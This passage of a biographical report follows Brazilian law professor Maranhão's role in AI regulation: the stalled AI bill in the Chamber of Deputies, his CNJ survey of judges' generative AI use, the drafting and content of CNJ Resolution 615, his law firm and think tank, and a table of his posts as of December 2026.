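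However, in October 2023 and July 2024 he asked the senators to improve the bill, and he never told them to reject it. The seminar slides are dated only by year, so the seminar may have been before or after the July hearing. He probably preferred a different approach while trying to amend the bill the Senate was likely to pass.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) that any advance depended on talks with the Senate. By July Congress had put off the vote until after the elections, according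 to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

On 1 October 2026 the Chamber was still discussing the bill and 37 attached proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There is no sign of a vote by early December. It is unclear whether Maranhão has taken part in the Chamber's debate.

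Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a bill on incentives for data centres but ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill, as Sobreira reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026). Data centres are only part of what Maranhão wanted, but the decision is closer to the division he described in 2022, which left investment to separate policies, than to the single law he has argued for since.

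## Rules for AI in the courts, legal practice and present posts (from 2024)

While the Senate was still debating the AI bill, Maranhão joined a second group drafting AI rules, this one for the courts. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) can issue such rules by resolution, without waiting for Congress. Its Resolution 332 of 2020 already covered AI, but on the assumption that courts would build their systems themselves or with partners. Once ChatGPT appeared, any judge or clerk could ask a chatbot to draft a ruling without the court knowing.

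### The working group and Maranhão's survey

Luís Roberto Barroso, then president of the CNJ, created a working group on AI in the judiciary on 30 November 2023. In the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência n. 338, de 30 de novembro de 2023* (2023), Barroso asked the group to revise Resolution 332 and propose rules on generative AI, including audits, risk management and lists of permitted, regulated and prohibited uses. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, a CNJ member, coordinated the group. An order of 31 January 2024 added Maranhão and several others. The group eventually had 30 members, including Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and Laura Schertel Mendes, who had led the Senate's commission of jurists, and Ricardo Campos, Maranhão's co-author on credit scoring.

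Maranhão's own contribution is clearest in a survey of judges and court staff that the CNJ conducted to guide the group. He coordinated the research with Bandeira de Mello and three CNJ employees, and he alone signed the analysis. In *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, Maranhão (2024) reported that about half of the respondents had tried generative AI, though not necessarily at work. Most of these users used it only rarely or occasionally. The tools were mainly ones openly available on the internet. Some users paid for their own, and very few had one from their court.

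Most users did not tell their colleagues or superiors that they used the tools, which worried Maranhão more than the amount of use. Respondents also doubted whether using them was lawful or ethical. He argued that such doubts encourage people to hide their use, and that colleagues can't review a draft properly if they don't know a machine wrote part of it. He therefore recommended that courts provide official tools, train their staff and vet suppliers.

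The CNJ sent the questionnaire to every judge and court employee, but answering was voluntary. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true share of users may have been below half. But some who hid their use from colleagues may also have hidden it from the CNJ. The finding about secrecy is more reliable, because neither problem gives users an obvious reason to claim they hid their use when they hadn't.

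Maranhão also warned against using chatbots to search for case law. They are trained to imitate human writing rather than to report facts, so they may cite rulings that do not exist. He advised checking the results, which is still sound advice because a judge who relies on a ruling has to know what it decided.

Maranhão compared foreign guidelines on whether to tell the parties that a court had used AI. UNESCO's draft guidelines recommended telling people when AI had helped to write a judgment that could affect their rights. The judiciaries of the United Kingdom and New Zealand did not require this. The British reason was that judges are personally responsible for what they sign and do not usually have to describe their preparatory work. Maranhão noted that the foreign courts with guidelines required transparency only within the institution, if at all.

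### From the draft to Resolution 615

On 9 September 2024, Bandeira de Mello published the group's draft and called a public hearing for later that month in the CNJ's *Edital de Convocação de Audiência Pública* (2024). The programme, the CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2024), lists Maranhão on the opening panel, which also launched the survey. Among the other speakers, Paula Sion de Souza Naves, of a criminal defence institute, was to argue for postponing generative AI in criminal cases. Rafael Leite Paulo, representing federal judges and the CNJ, chose a title about the risk of letting risks guide AI regulation.

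The hearing ran from 25 to 27 September. The working group approved a revised text on 12 December 2024, and the full council voted on the matter on 18 February 2025. Barroso issued the final version as the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*. It replaced Resolution 332 and took effect 120 days after publication. Courts had 12 months from publication to adapt existing systems.

Several rules became looser between the CNJ's September draft and the resolution.

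| | Draft of September 2024 | Resolution 615 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI helps to write a ruling | A footnote must disclose it | The judge may disclose it; the court's internal system must record it automatically |
| A judge wants to use a private subscription | Barred unless the supervising committee authorises it | Allowed if the court offers no tailored system and the judge meets conditions on training, data and use |
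| A system assesses personality or behaviour to predict crime | Banned | Banned as part of the reasoning of a judicial decision |
| Someone breaks the rules | Investigation and, where appropriate, punishment | Non-disciplinary monitoring by the committee, which can refer problems to the competent authority |

The final rule on disclosure resembles the foreign practice that Maranhão described, and the automatic record addresses his worry about hidden use. But no source credits him with either provision, and the draft with the compulsory footnote came from a group he belonged to. Other members, the courts or speakers at the hearing could equally have prompted the change.

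The group's approval doesn't show that its members supported every provision of the final text either. The CNJ (2024) version of 12 December banned any system that did not allow people to review both its results and the data behind them. The ban in the resolution mentions only the results, although another article still requires systems to let users examine the data. The resolution also bans using personal profiles to justify decisions in labour cases, which the December ban did not cover.

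### What courts have to do

The resolution classifies uses of AI as prohibited, high-risk or low-risk. It prohibits systems that people cannot review, systems that predict crime in the way described above, and systems that rank people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to judge the merit of their claims or testimony. It also prohibits courts from using biometric data to recognise emotions.

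High-risk uses include assessing evidence, deciding whether facts amount to a crime, and concluding how the law applies to particular facts. They also include profiling people's behaviour and, with some exceptions, monitoring them through biometrics. Before using such a system, a court must document how it works, take steps against bias and, where technically possible, keep automatic logs and make the results explainable. It must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, publish the conclusions and keep auditing the system.

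Low-risk uses include grouping cases, summarising documents, finding relevant precedents, transcribing hearings and preparing draft texts under a judge's supervision. Maranhão's teaching slides make a similar distinction between organising cases and deciding them. Courts must periodically review whether low-risk systems still qualify as low-risk. They must also register low-risk and high-risk systems on Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for court AI.

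The line between drafting and deciding is hard to apply to a language model. If a judge has concluded that a debt is too old to be claimed in court and asks a chatbot to write up that conclusion, the task is low-risk because the chatbot follows the judge's instructions. But if the judge gives it the facts and asks whether the debt is too old, the chatbot applies the law to a particular case, which is high-risk. The two requests may produce almost identical paragraphs. The resolution also counts a task that prepares for a high-risk one as low-risk, so a judge could describe the second request as preparation.

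Judges may not use private or external generative models for tasks classified as high-risk. They must complete training before using these models for permitted tasks. They may not enter confidential documents unless the documents have first been anonymised or other safeguards protect the data, and the supplier may not use court data for unauthorised purposes such as training models. A judge who uses a private subscription must report this to the court.

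Human supervision applies to every class. The judge must interpret, check and revise what a generative system produces, and remains fully responsible for the decision. Systems must allow corrections and may never replace the user's final authority. These duties depend heavily on the judge's attention. A tired reader may accept a draft because it is fluent, a danger that Maranhão's report calls automation bias. An internal log records that someone used AI, but not how carefully they read the result.

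The resolution lets judges decide whether to disclose their use of AI, even though it requires courts to tell outside users clearly when AI plays a part in the services they receive. Disclosure to the parties would add another check, because a litigant who knew that a chatbot had helped with a ruling might look harder for invented facts or precedents. But litigants can already challenge such errors on appeal, whatever their origin, and a compulsory footnote might lead them to attack sound rulings merely because AI was involved.

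Article 32 of the resolution is closest to Maranhão's academic work. It requires systems to give judges and staff access to the premises and method behind an output. In 2021 he argued that judges need to be able to trace a system's reasoning, although the records do not link him to Article 32. The requirement is harder to meet with a language model than with coded rules.

### The supervising committee

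The resolution created a National Committee on AI in the Judiciary to supervise its application. The committee can reclassify systems, set audit standards and restrict particular commercial tools. Members from the bar, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society can speak, but only the judges and CNJ representatives can vote.

The CNJ's original appointment order, *Portaria Presidência nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025), does not list Maranhão as a member, and neither does the version with amendments up to 30 March 2026, *Portaria nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025). Mendes represents the bar. The full civil-society seat went to Natacha Moraes de Oliveira, the Supreme Court's secretary for technology and innovation, who had also belonged to the working group.

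The attendance lists for the committee's first meeting, on 30 September 2025, and its meeting on 7 November do not include him either. At the first meeting, members planned a survey of the systems courts were using, a basic training curriculum and guidance on prompts, according to the CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025). The CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025) records that by November they had found that few courts were using Sinapses properly. This is a serious weakness because the scheme relies on registration to show which systems exist. The committee decided to reconsider the platform's role and to postpone changes to the resolution until courts had more experience with it.

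### Law firm and think tank

Maranhão also practises law. He is a partner in Maranhão & Menezes Advogados with Josie Menezes and Bernardo Fico, the executive director of Lawgorithm. According to The Latin American Lawyer, all three came from Opice Blum e Bruno Advogados Associados and started with six other professionals. Maranhão & Menezes focuses on digital law, particularly AI, and also covers data protection, competition and administrative law. Menezes previously advised the president of the Superior Court of Justice on public tenders and contracts.

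The announcement of the firm's opening is undated but mentions Bill 2338/2023, so it dates from 2023 or later. Maranhão advises clients on AI while taking part in public debate about its regulation. Other practising lawyers also served on the CNJ's working group.

According to the same announcement, he previously worked on several CNJ committees on data protection in the courts and in the "extrajudicial sphere", which in Brazil usually means notaries and registries. The announcement does not name or date the committees, and no official order confirming the appointments has been found.

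He is also a director of the Legal Grounds Institute, a think tank that works on digital services regulation, media policy, media education and data protection. Menezes coordinates its infrastructure unit. The CNJ's working-group order lists Maranhão and Campos as directors of "Instituto LGPD". This is probably the same organisation, since Maranhão had told the Senate three months earlier that he was a director of Legal Grounds. However, LGPD is also the usual abbreviation for Brazil's data protection law, and neither the order nor the firm's announcement connects the two names.

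### Posts as of December 2026

Maranhão's other posts are in fields he worked in early in his career. BrCris lists him on the executive committee of IAAIL, the society that awarded his student prize, and on the steering committee of the International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems (DEON). It also lists him as a co-chair of DEON, without giving a year. He edits the *Revista Brasileira de Filosofia*, where he published his two articles on the logic of norms in 2009.

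The BrCris copy dates from January 2026, but the biographical note is undated. The note doesn't mention the Senate commission or the CNJ working group, so parts of it may be several years older. None of the evidence is recent enough to prove that Maranhão still holds any particular post in December 2026.

| Post | Latest evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Associate professor, USP | BrCris, copy of January 2026; the CNJ hearing programme of September 2024 also gives USP as his affiliation | Very likely current, not confirmed |
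| President, Lawgorithm | BrCris, copy of January 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Director, Legal Grounds Institute | The Latin American Lawyer, undated, 2023 or later; CNJ order of January 2024, if "Instituto LGPD" is the same body | Not confirmed |
| Executive committee member, IAAIL | BrCris, copy of January 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Steering committee member, DEON | BrCris, copy of January 2026 | Not confirmed |
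| Editor, *Revista Brasileira de Filosofia* | BrCris, copy of January 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Partner, Maranhão & Menezes | The Latin American Lawyer, undated, 2023 or later | Not confirmed |
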